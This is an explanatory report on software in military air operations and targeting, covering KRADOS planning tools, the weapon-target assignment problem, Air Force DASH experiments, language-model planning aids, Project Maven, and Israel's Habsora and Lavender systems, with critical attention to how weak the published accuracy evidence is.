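The center in Qatar, which directs American air operations in the Middle East, first used KRADOS for real operations in May 2021. The suite then had nine applications, and staff ran it alongside TBMCS, according to Volpe in *609th AOC optimizes ATO production, first to use KRADOS operationally*. On 20 November 2022 the center began producing its orders without TBMCS or the old planning toolkit, according to AFCENT, the Air Force command for the region. KRADOS includes Slapshot, which builds the master attack plan; Jigsaw, which plans the tankers; and MaiTai, which shows commanders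 the available forces. Because the programs share data, staff should have to copy less information between systems.

Planning software can move data, check a plan for conflicts or propose the plan itself. A hypothetical tanker plan shows how different these jobs are. The tanker has 40 tonnes of fuel for other aircraft. Four flights of four fighters will meet it during the morning, and each flight needs 10 tonnes and 20 minutes to refuel. A planner then has to delay one flight from 10:00 to 10:40.

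Software that only transfers data will copy the new time into the tanker's schedule and the airspace plan, even though another flight is booked from 10:30 to 10:50. Software that checks the plan will flag the overlap, and the planner has to resolve it.

Software that proposes a plan compares the possible solutions. If the delayed fighters wait until 10:50, they will burn another two tonnes of fuel between them, which the tanker does not have. The software therefore recommends a second tanker 100 kilometres away with 15 tonnes to spare. The planner might still refuse, perhaps because that tanker is reserved for damaged aircraft returning home and nobody has entered this in the database.

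In 1991, CAFMS mostly moved data. KRADOS also moves data, and Volpe reports that KRADOS automates planning work that staff used to do by hand or in separate programs. AFCENT says its tools "optimize tanker mission planning," which suggests that Jigsaw at least helps to propose plans. But AFCENT did not explain what Jigsaw calculates or how much of the result planners have to change. A tool that minimises fuel use could remove the slack that the Gulf War planners had to put back.

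### How much time KRADOS saves

The best-known figure for KRADOS comes from Colonel Richard Lopez, who then led Kessel Run. He told GovCIO Media & Research that staff could complete "certain steps" in planning the two orders in two or three hours, compared with eight under TBMCS. He attributed the improvement to the whole suite, not to any one program.

This result is plausible, especially if staff had been retyping the same information into several systems, but it is the developer's claim and has no published method behind it. The interview does not make clear which steps took less time, how many sorties the orders contained, how many people worked on them, or whether the eight hours and the two or three hours came from timed trials or estimates. The figures cover only part of the 72-hour cycle and do not measure errors or late changes.

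The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently checks whether new equipment works under realistic conditions. In 2020, DOT&E reported that the Air Force would not run full operational tests of the new software, Block 20, until the software could replace the existing system. In 2023, DOT&E found that there was not enough data to judge whether Block 20 was effective.

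DOT&E reached the same conclusion a year later in *Air Operations Center*, its report for the 2024 financial year. By then Block 20 included KRADOS. Testers had watched two trials run by the program office and seen staff use the software in a major exercise, but none of these counted as an operational test. Cybersecurity testers had also visited a center where Block 20 was installed, but operational constraints and decisions by the system's administrators prevented them from testing it.

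About two years after the center in Qatar stopped using TBMCS, the Air Force told DOT&E that it would test Block 20 once the software could support air operations "across the entire spectrum of conflict." Software can be good enough for one center's daily work without being ready for a large war, so the Qatar center's experience is weak evidence of how KRADOS would handle 3,000 sorties a day and hundreds of late changes.

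### Developments in 2026

In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, American special operations forces used a tool that converts top-secret intelligence about threats to aircraft to the lower "secret" classification and sends it to cockpits and drone control stations. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, described the tool to a Senate committee, as Seck reported in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury, AFSOC chief says* (2026). Conley said that the process took two or three seconds, compared with 20 to 30 minutes when people did it.

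The tool helps crews avoid threats, but as Conley described it, it moves information and does not propose a route. He said humans were "on the loop," meaning they supervised the transfer of intelligence, not an attack. The time saved could matter a great deal to a drone flying towards a missile launcher that has just moved. Conley also said the command had data indicating that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft," but Seck's article included none of it. To check the claim, outsiders would need to know how many crews changed course because of a warning and how many would otherwise have flown within range of a working missile.

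NATO designed its Air Command and Control System to do a broader job than KRADOS, giving member countries common software for planning missions and for tracking and directing aircraft in flight. A common system could prevent the kind of incompatibility that kept the Navy from receiving the 1991 order electronically, but only among countries that adopt it.

The U.S. Air Force is planning successors to its current systems. On 18 February 2026, Kessel Run announced a program for a "next generation" air operations center, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kessel Run Launches Program for 'Next-Gen' Air Operations Center*. Kessel Run planned to issue a final request for proposals in November 2026 and award a contract in June 2027. It wants AI and machine learning "to accelerate decision-making," and better ways to combine and display data. This could mean software that proposes much more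 of the plan, but the announcement didn't give details.

Some officers would like to go further and stop assigning most targets a day in advance. In 2016 Major General Thomas Deale, director of operations at Air Combat Command, called the Gulf War method "archaic" and compared it to broadcast television in an age of on-demand viewing. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he expected strike aircraft to take off knowing only roughly where they were going and receive their targets late in the flight. Glosson's planners had tried a rougher version of this by telephone.

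## Matching weapons to targets by algorithm

If strike aircraft took off without fixed targets, as Deale proposed, someone would have to choose a weapon for each target within minutes. Mathematicians have studied a simplified version of that choice since the 1950s, and software can now solve very large cases. In 2025 the U.S. Air Force began testing AI tools on a more realistic version that also involves fuel, routes and supporting aircraft. The published results show a large gain in speed but provide much less evidence about the quality of the tools' options.

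### The weapon-target assignment problem

Planners have a stock of weapons and a list of targets, and no weapon is certain to work. The weapon-target assignment problem is to find the plan that leaves the least target value intact on average. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, and Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, write it in nearly the same way:

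minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here i numbers the weapons and j numbers the targets. Vⱼ is the value planners assign to target j to show how much its destruction matters. Weapon i destroys target j with probability pᵢⱼ, so the target survives that weapon with probability 1 − pᵢⱼ. The plan consists of the xᵢⱼ, each of which is 1 if weapon i goes to target j and 0 if it does not. Any number raised to the power 0 is 1, so weapons sent elsewhere do not affect a target's probability of survival.

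The symbol Π means "multiply over all the weapons", which gives the target's overall chance of survival. Multiplying that by Vⱼ gives the target's expected remaining value, and Σ adds up these values for all the targets. Each weapon can go to at most one target.

Suppose there are three weapons and two targets, a missile launcher worth 10 and a fuel depot worth 6. Every weapon has a 0.7 chance of destroying either target.

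| Weapons on the launcher | Weapons on the depot | Launcher value left | Depot value left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.27 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 2.70 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.00 | 0.54 | 3.54 |
| 0 | 3 | 10.00 | 0.16 | 10.16 |

The best plan sends two weapons to the launcher and one to the depot. The launcher, worth 10 points, then has a 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 chance of surviving, which gives it an expected surviving value of 0.9 points. The depot, worth 6 points, has a 0.3 chance of surviving, which gives it an expected surviving value of 1.8 points.

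The first weapon sent to the launcher removes 7 points, the second 2.1 and the third 0.63. A weapon's value against a target therefore depends on what else the plan sends there, so planners cannot give each pairing a fixed score and add up the scores. They could if each target could receive only one weapon, and a standard method from 1955 would then find the best plan quickly. The problem is also easy when the weapons are identical, because a program can keep sending the next one wherever it removes the most value. In the example, the program would send the first weapon to the launcher, the second to the depot and the third to the launcher.

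Real weapon stocks are mixed, and planners often send several weapons to one target. If every weapon is used, three weapons can be assigned to two targets in only eight ways, but twenty weapons can be assigned to twenty targets in 20²⁰ ways, about 1 followed by 26 zeros. Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the general problem is NP-complete, so it belongs to a large class of problems for which nobody has found a method guaranteed to be fast on every large case.

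Some large cases can be solved quickly. According to Ahuja and colleagues, no existing method in 2003 could find the provably best plan even for 20 weapons and 20 targets. Their own methods solved cases with up to 80 of each exactly, and came close to the best plan for 200 of each within seconds. In *Solving Large‐Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch‐Price‐And‐Cut* (2025), Bertsimas and Paskov solved cases with 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop.

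The newer methods treat each possible set of weapons for a target as a package. Three weapons give seven possible packages for each target, and the program can calculate a single score for each package in advance. Thousands of weapons would produce far too many packages to list, so the program starts with a few and adds only those that could improve the plan. It then splits the remaining possibilities into branches and discards any branch that cannot contain a better plan than the best one found so far.

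Pytlak and colleagues apply this approach to a harder version of the problem, in which new targets appear at random during the fighting. Their program plans several stages ahead, carries out only the first stage and then plans again with the latest information. Waiting can save weapons. If a crew fires one weapon at the launcher, checks the result and fires a second only after a miss, the launcher still has a 0.09 chance of surviving, but the crew uses an average of 1.3 weapons instead of 2. But the launcher may fire or drive away in the meantime.

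Computing power is therefore no longer the main obstacle. Glosson's 3,000 sorties a day in 1991 would be well within the problem size that Bertsimas and Paskov handled. But the basic formula does not include tankers, escorts, take-off times or harm to civilians. Planners can add these as constraints, but someone has to supply the figures.

### An example with cloud

Suppose one of the three weapons is infrared-guided and the other two are satellite-guided. Cloud then drifts over the launcher and cuts the infrared weapon's chance of success there from 0.7 to 0.1, but nobody updates the database.

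The program still assigns two weapons to the launcher and one to the depot. Any of the three weapons could be the one sent to the depot, and the program calculates that each choice leaves 2.7 points. That is correct if the infrared weapon goes to the depot. If it goes to the launcher, the launcher survives with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and accounts for 2.7 points alone. With the depot's 1.8, the total is 4.5, two-thirds more than the program predicted.

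With the correct figure, the program would have sent the infrared weapon to the depot with no loss. A faster computer or a better algorithm would not have helped, because the program correctly solved the problem it was given.

Cloud can cause another error even when every probability is right on average. Suppose infrared weapons always hit in clear weather and never hit through cloud, and the forecast gives a 30 percent chance of cloud. Each weapon then has a 0.7 chance of success. The formula treats the weapons' failures as independent, so for two weapons it gives the launcher a 0.09 chance of survival. But both weapons will fail if the cloud comes, so the launcher's actual chance is 0.3. A planner who knows this would send two different kinds of weapon.

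### The first two DASH experiments

The Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, are two-week experiments in Las Vegas in which software developers build tools for battle managers and then test them in simulated combat. They are part of the Advanced Battle Management System, the service's contribution to Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). CJADC2 is the US effort to link the sensors, headquarters and weapons of all services and allies. The organisers divide battle management into small decisions and test one at a time.

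For DASH 1, in April 2025, four companies and a military coding team built tools to recommend how to respond to something on the battlefield, whether by attack, rescue or resupply. According to an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), American and Canadian battle managers first worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then through a similar one with the new software. Average decision time fell by a factor of seven, the software produced three times as many valid solutions, and its error rate was about the same as the humans'. Because the software always came second, some of the improvement may have come from practice.

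That summer, DASH 2 addressed the assignment problem of choosing the best available weapon for an identified target. Six companies and one military team watched crews do the job by hand and then built tools for it. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that ran the experiment, gave the results in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software generated courses of action in about 8 seconds and offered ten options, while the operators took 16 minutes and offered three.

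Some of the ten were not viable. In Claude's example, the software failed to take the weather into account and proposed an infrared weapon for a target under cloud. He partly blamed the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in checks, and expected later versions to handle such details. They may well do so, because a weather check is easy to write once somebody has thought of it, but it is harder to think of all the other checks before the software is used in combat.

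The official figures for DASH 2 are difficult to reconcile with Claude's. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports 30 times as many options as human-only teams produced, while Claude's figure is about three times as many. It also credits two companies with more than 6,000 solutions each for roughly 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. The figures may count different things, such as a short list shown to an operator and everything the program generated, but neither account explains the difference.

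The number of options the software generates matters less than whether they are valid. Henley reports that the software was about as accurate as humans, and that in one case a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent, although this was a projection rather than a test result. At 70 percent, a list of 300 options would include 90 invalid ones.

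Claude's 8 seconds also covered only generating the options. If an officer then spent 30 seconds checking each of the ten, the whole job would take just over five minutes, still about a third of the 16 minutes that crews needed. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, could lead the officer to skip those checks and approve the infrared weapon.

### DASH 3

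The best-known result comes from DASH 3, in September 2025. Seven teams again built tools, this time to generate complete courses of action. A bomber's course of action might include its route, refuelling, surveillance and attacks on enemy air defences. Operators from the United States, Britain and Canada worked on the same kinds of problem. Some were routine, such as planning an air strike or finding new bases for aircraft whose airfield had been damaged. Others were less familiar, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

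Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software generated courses of action in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. Judges considered 97 percent of the best tool's options viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the humans'. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the team behind the experiments, called the software "up to 90% faster", which is slightly less than those times imply.

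The 97 percent is the score of one tool out of seven, and the Air Force did not publish the other six scores. The top score exaggerates how good a tool is because it usually includes some luck. If seven tools each had a true validity rate of 85 percent and judges marked 30 options from each, the best score would average about 93 percent by chance alone. Luck of this size could not explain the 49-point gap. But the comparison is between the best software and the typical human, and the best crew might have scored well above 48 percent.

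Ohlund said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training, given them an hour and put them under pressure. Most knew air operations but not the Navy, space or electronic warfare problems in the scenario, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The experiment also used unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data the operators normally use.

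Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material beforehand, including tables of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. Some operators forgot or misremembered parts of it. The winning company had reformatted all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. This preparation was legitimate, and a real headquarters could do the same with its standing data. But the times of 19 minutes and "under a minute" do not cover the same amount of work, because the company's staff had done part of the software's job before the clock started.

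The professionals' score of 48 percent probably reflects the scenario as much as their ability. In DASH 2, where the task was narrower and more familiar, humans and machines were about equally accurate. Software most likely has a large advantage when a crew must quickly combine a lot of unfamiliar data, and a smaller one in the crew's ordinary work. The larger advantage would be valuable in war, which does produce unfamiliar problems, but the experiment cannot show how often it would appear.

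DASH 3 was also a poor test of whether developers had fixed the error with the cloud. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff announced effects such as airfield closures and delays. Ohlund reported that the team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant outputs. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an operator who was sceptical at first, said that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and gave the crew a good starting point. If a crew has to finish the remaining fifth of a plan, the comparison should include the time that takes.

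The published accounts leave out facts needed to judge the result: how many crews took part, how many options the judges marked, what counted as "viable", and whether the judges knew which options came from software. Nearly all the figures come from the organisation that ran the experiments. The speed gain is very probably real, because it is so large and appeared in so many forms. But the claim that software makes better plans than trained people rests on a single experiment with unusual conditions. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

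### Linking the tools together in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force tested three of those steps in sequence, in an experiment called the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint (MASH). According to *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), one tool recommended actions crews could take against a target. A second ranked the weapons and other means of carrying out each action. A third added the support each option would need, such as refuelling. Six companies and the military's own developers built the tools, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

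Tools need to be more accurate when they are linked than when they are run separately, because errors accumulate. If each of three tools is right nine times out of ten and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 73 percent of the time. Operators can catch some mistakes between steps, but only if they stop to check the intermediate results.

The Air Force has not published an accuracy figure for MASH. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that analysis was continuing and that early trends mirrored the previous gains in speed. The most specific evidence comes from Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, who said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour to complete one tasking a week earlier, but completed five or six in that time with the software. But the team had also had a week to get used to the scenario, and the developers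 sat behind the operators and changed the software based on their comments. The experiment did show that programs from competing companies could work together in one sequence, which would let the Air Force replace a weak tool without replacing the whole system.

A Space Force officer led the crew in the next DASH, which the Air Force reported in September 2026. The experiments have become more realistic since 2025. In this one, the rules of engagement changed while the crew was working, so an option that was lawful when the software proposed it might not have been lawful a few minutes later. The laboratory's software recorded how each trial went, with and without the new tools, and showed the results to operators and developers in real time. However, Henley gives no figures for speed or accuracy in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, so the public results are less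 precise than they were in 2025.

### Language models as planning advisers

Ohlund's comments on hallucinations suggest that at least some of the DASH tools used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These models appeal to planners because much of the information they need is in written orders, intelligence summaries and doctrine, which an assignment algorithm cannot read. The American military has had several projects that use them. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that Scale AI adapted for military use in 2024, and Thunderforge, a planning system that Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft began building in 2025. Both can generate courses of action.

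Other countries are working on similar systems. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose a South Korean design that would cover the whole planning process. They also point out that secrecy makes it hard to tell how mature any existing system is. It is also hard to tell how mature the Maven Smart System is, the American targeting software that can also pair weapons with targets. Because of this secrecy, most of the public evidence on language models comes from researchers testing them outside the armed forces.

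Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025), two engineers at the German Aerospace Center, used a language model to assign interceptors to targets in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*. They simulated ten interceptors defending three sites against ten incoming targets. Every few seconds, their program sent a small OpenAI model a table of distances, speeds, threat levels and priorities, and the model returned a list matching interceptors to targets. Each reply took one or two seconds, and all ten targets were intercepted.

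This was a weak test. In the published procedure, a classical algorithm can make the first assignment, and the model was told to keep the previous assignment unless a change was clearly better. A model that only repeated the first assignment might also have succeeded. The targets flew without manoeuvring, and classical algorithms performed about as well as the model. A computer can solve a case of this size exactly in a fraction of a second, so a language model would be useful only if it could do something else, such as finding a relevant fact in a written report.

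General-purpose language models are poorly suited to handling the numerical and geometric limits of a real battlefield, according to *IFPV* (2026), which describes a planning system made of several cooperating AI programs. The system improved mission success by 19.4 percent and cut average operational cost by 41.7 percent compared with asking one language model for a plan in a single step. This favours breaking the work into smaller parts, though a single request is a weak baseline.

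*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of whether language models notice what matters. It covers mission analysis, in which a staff works out its tasks, limits, assumptions and risks before anyone proposes a course of action. The researchers, most of them from Scale AI, gave twenty models ten invented crises, each with ten to twelve documents. Some reports were unconfirmed and some figures contradicted one another. Military planners had written 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the briefs the models produced.

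The best model met 62 percent of the required points. Across the main group of models, the pass rate was 58 percent for points stated in a single document, 49 percent for points that required combining several facts, and 33 percent for judgements that appeared in no document. In one scenario, the United States was protecting civilians in Cuba while also preparing, on paper only, for regime change. A good brief had to recognise that the two efforts must stay separate, because otherwise the protective operation would look like an invasion.

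About 60 percent of the failures were omissions, while fewer than 2 percent were classed as plainly incorrect or unsupported statements. Each brief also contained about four specific mistakes that the planners had listed in advance, such as treating a moderately confident assessment as a fact. An omission is hard for a busy officer to catch because there is no wrong sentence to notice. The option to use an infrared weapon under cloud had the same kind of error, since it left out the weather without stating anything false.

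No human staff wrote briefs for comparison, so these scores do not show that the models were worse than people. The 3,000-word limit may also have lowered the models' scores. Another AI model did the grading, although it agreed with the majority of a panel of planners at least as well as the planners agreed with one another. The content filter on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cut off every brief in one scenario and four out of five in another, a problem unrelated to the model's judgement. A headquarters that relied on that model would have had to replace it in the middle of a crisis.

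A language model's fluent answer can also hide a bad decision. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), nine models acted as civilian air traffic controllers in conversations with pilots. Showing them an example transcript made eight of the nine sound more like human controllers, but did not improve the judged quality of their instructions. The study recommends keeping current models out of direct control and using them to draft routine messages, support training or review recordings. Battle managers also direct aircraft largely by voice, so the same risk probably applies to them, although the study did not test combat.

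The evidence is somewhat better for a more modest task, looking things up. *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (Dantas, 2026) describes a tool that searches a manual and passes the relevant passages to a small language model, all on one computer with no internet connection. Three Brazilian fighter pilots gave its answers average ratings between 4.00 and 4.40 out of 5, depending on the model. On a question about the weaknesses of one formation, every pilot gave every model a 3, probably because the search had failed to find the right passage.

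Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) compared a similar tool with four Brazilian Air Force image analysts on a ten-question test about identifying electronic equipment. Three analysts scored 10 and the fourth scored 8, and they took 26.5 minutes on average. The tool scored 8 in 7.1 minutes when it answered each question with a single letter. When the researchers required a short justification for each answer, which an officer would need in order to check the answer, the tool still scored 8 but took 20.3 minutes.

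## How software finds and proposes targets

The assignment programs and DASH tools began with targets that somebody had already found. Since 2017 the American military has also used AI to find them, through Project Maven. Israeli intelligence officers have described similar systems that listed buildings and people to attack in Gaza. Both militaries can now produce targets much faster, but they have published very little about how often the software is wrong.

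### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Google supplied some of the early algorithms, then let its contract lapse after employees protested in 2018. Palantir, a data company, later built the Maven Smart System, the platform that headquarters now use. It displays the output of image-recognition models, many of them made by other companies and agencies.

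Much of the public history of Project Maven comes from a 2026 book of the same name by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson. The program's budget is classified, and the Pentagon has long refused journalists' requests for its records. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, praises the book's neutrality but says readers might wonder whether Manson's sources sometimes gave her a curated view.

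### From data feed to strike

In 2024 the version of Maven Smart System at U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. These included drone video, satellite pictures, radar, intercepted signals and written reports, according to a guide from CSIS, a Washington research institute, titled *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Many sensors use their own data formats, so much of the platform's value comes from putting everything on one map. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven until 2021, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

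Image-recognition models search the pictures for objects such as vehicles. Developers train a model on pictures that people have labelled. A single algorithm may need 10,000 of them, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book. The trained model gives each object it detects a label and a score. Someone has to set the minimum score for an object to appear on an analyst's screen. A low threshold shows the analyst more real vehicles, but also more rocks mislabelled as vehicles. On the Maven Smart System, a possible target appears in a yellow box, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label.

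Video was a particular problem for the early models. They examined each frame separately, so the boxes flickered on and off as a model recognised an object in one frame and missed it in the next. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson told Hendrix (2026) that analysts in Somalia found the flickering so distracting that they soon stopped using the software. The developers also had to choose between drawing a box around a person and covering the person with a blob, which could hide a weapon.

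The platform then combines the detections with other intelligence. For example, a model might label a vehicle in a satellite picture as an air defence radar. If an aircraft has recently picked up radar signals from the same spot, the label is much more likely to be right. But if the second source is a report by an analyst who looked at the same picture, the map would show two sources that both rely on that picture.

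If the staff decide the vehicle may be worth attacking, they add it to a list. In a tool called Target Workbench, operators approve or reject targets, prioritize them and send orders to the units that will attack, according to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya. The platform also ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could reach each target. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The demonstrations don't show whether the software also considers which of these aircraft will be needed for other targets.

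After the attack, staff check the damage with drones or satellites and record the result. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the system can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. An error in a report could therefore send aircraft back to a wreck or remove a working radar from the list.

The platform's developers identified six points in this cycle where a human had a role. Manson found in reporting from 2023 and 2024 that software had replaced the human at three of them and reduced the human to supervising at a fourth. A commander still makes the final decision to strike, so the Maven Smart System is a decision-support system with a human in the loop. But the human's part can be small. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

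### What language models add

Image-recognition models find objects, while language models help staff work with the results. According to CSIS, staff can ask questions in ordinary English, search documents they upload and build simple assistants for particular jobs. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told Manson that language models could also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections, help interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action.

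If a model reports that trucks have visited a warehouse every Tuesday night for two months, an analyst can check the dates against the pictures. A claim that the trucks are carrying missile parts is harder to check, because it is an inference about cargo nobody has photographed. Language models also do some of the paperwork. The platform has a tool for deciding which intelligence the United States may share with allies, which is normally a slow process.

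Anthropic's Claude began running these functions when Palantir brought it onto classified networks, following a partnership announced in November 2024. Klare reports that commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by importance. The press has reported that the military used Claude through Maven in the war on Iran, and Manson's reporting supports this, but no public record shows what instructions staff gave Claude, how often they changed its answers or which strikes it affected. The Pentagon has since ordered its suppliers to stop using Claude after a dispute over contract terms. CSIS could not establish which company's model would replace it.

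An anonymous NGA official told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. The published accounts give no method for the figure. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found omissions in briefs written by other models, which is a reason to ask what this software leaves out when it summarises thousands of detections in a paragraph.

### How accurate the image recognition is

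In the best-known comparison with people, from 2024, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven's algorithms did so about 60 percent of the time, and 30 percent in snow, according to Bloomberg figures repeated by the Kyiv Independent. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so these figures are probably a poor guide to the current software.

Other results vary widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports about 80 percent accuracy a week into the first combat trials in the Middle East. In Somalia, where Maven arrived at about the same time, more than half of its detections were wrong, according to Kraus. One group of models succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan but only 30 percent in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than against dusty ground. During the war in Ukraine, developers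 narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen that were useful there.

Such percentages can also leave out false alarms. A model that correctly labels 60 of 100 tanks scores 60 per cent, however many tractors it also labels as tanks. False alarms matter a great deal when software searches a large area containing few targets. Maven was still making ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it reached Ukraine, according to *Point, click, destroy*.

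Suppose analysts search 100 square kilometres containing 20 enemy vehicles. If the software finds 60 percent of them and makes ten false detections per square kilometre, it will mark 12 real vehicles and 1,000 false ones. An analyst who spent ten seconds on each would need nearly three hours. Analysts can narrow the search to roads or to places where other sensors have detected something, but they may then miss vehicles elsewhere, as Igloo White's analysts did in Laos.

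During a live raid in Somalia, an algorithm spotted someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says* reports that analysts using the software sorted through 40 percent more imagery than in the previous year. That increase is more believable than a tenfold gain, because people still have to review the results.

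Recent official figures mostly concern speed. In a speech in May 2025, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the NGA's director, said nothing was more vital in targeting than telling combatants from non-combatants. Yet he said the best way to judge a year's progress was to "measure how quickly you're running inference," meaning how fast the models process new data. Whitworth (2025) reported in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* that this processing time had fallen by 80 percent. A faster model does not necessarily make fewer mistakes. Whitworth also announced that the agency had accredited its first two image models, one of them for Maven, under a new set of standards.

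The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office, does not list Maven among its department-wide or Army programs. This may change, because in March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered that the Maven Smart System become a program of record, which gives it a permanent place in the budget. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war on Iran.

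### Claims about speed and staff

According to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the American cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps practised finding targets, choosing among them and firing at them.

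Probasco's study covers how the Army developed the software but does not define "performance" or give the data behind the comparison. Her team interviewed people involved in the work and watched one exercise. The two numbers may not count the same jobs. The 2,000 seem to include supporting staff, while the 20 exclude the analysts who labelled the training pictures and the engineers from at least 21 companies who built the software. The 2003 staff also had to find a real enemy. Whitworth repeated the claim in 2025 and said the new cell had exceeded the old one's performance, but gave no new data.

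Wikipedia's *Project Maven* records a smaller estimate from one senior targeting officer, of 80 targets an hour with the software and 30 without. This is one person's estimate, but it compares the same job done in two ways. If each officer works two or three times as fast, a whole headquarters could speed up by more than that, because the platform also removes delays when one office passes work to another. For example, soldiers no longer have to copy detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

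Officials also say that Maven raised the number of targets American forces could strike in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models then raised it to 5,000. CSIS repeats the tenfold figure and cites the more than 1,000 targets that American forces struck on the first day of the war on Iran. The published accounts do not explain where the baseline of under 100 comes from. It can't be a general limit on American air power before Maven, because planners in the 1991 Gulf War scheduled an average of about 2,700 sorties a day. Many of those were flown by tankers and escorts, but attacks certainly numbered more than 100 a day.

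The first day of a war is also a poor test of how quickly a system finds targets, because staffs have had months or years to prepare the list. Over the first 38 days in Iran, the average was about 340 targets a day. Manson herself said that the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI." Maven probably let staffs prepare more strikes with fewer people, but the number the United States carried out also depended on its stocks of aircraft and missiles and on its leaders' decisions.

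### Habsora and Lavender

The Israeli military has publicly acknowledged using Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel", which recommends buildings and other places to attack. In November 2023 the military's website described a system that extracts intelligence automatically and makes recommendations to a human analyst. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, said earlier that year that the military's targeting software produced 100 new targets a day during the May 2021 war in Gaza. He said the military had previously found about 50 a year there.

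The journalist Yuval Abraham gave a more critical account that November in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication. Intelligence officers told him that Habsora had helped the military list the homes of suspected members of Hamas and other armed groups, including junior members. One former officer called the result a "mass assassination factory." No error rate for Habsora is public. Accuracy is also only part of the question, because the system could correctly identify a Hamas member's home in a building where all the other residents were civilians.

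The Lavender program lists people as possible targets. In April 2024 Abraham published a second investigation, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The score was based on clues such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often. Early in the war that began in October 2023, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. A separate program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked person entered the family home, where the military often attacked them.

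According to these officers, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 10 percent were wrong. The military then approved the list for general use, and officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 had no link to an armed group or only a loose one. The officers said the mistakes included police and rescue workers, militants' relatives, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Confirming that the target was a man would not have caught most of these mistakes.

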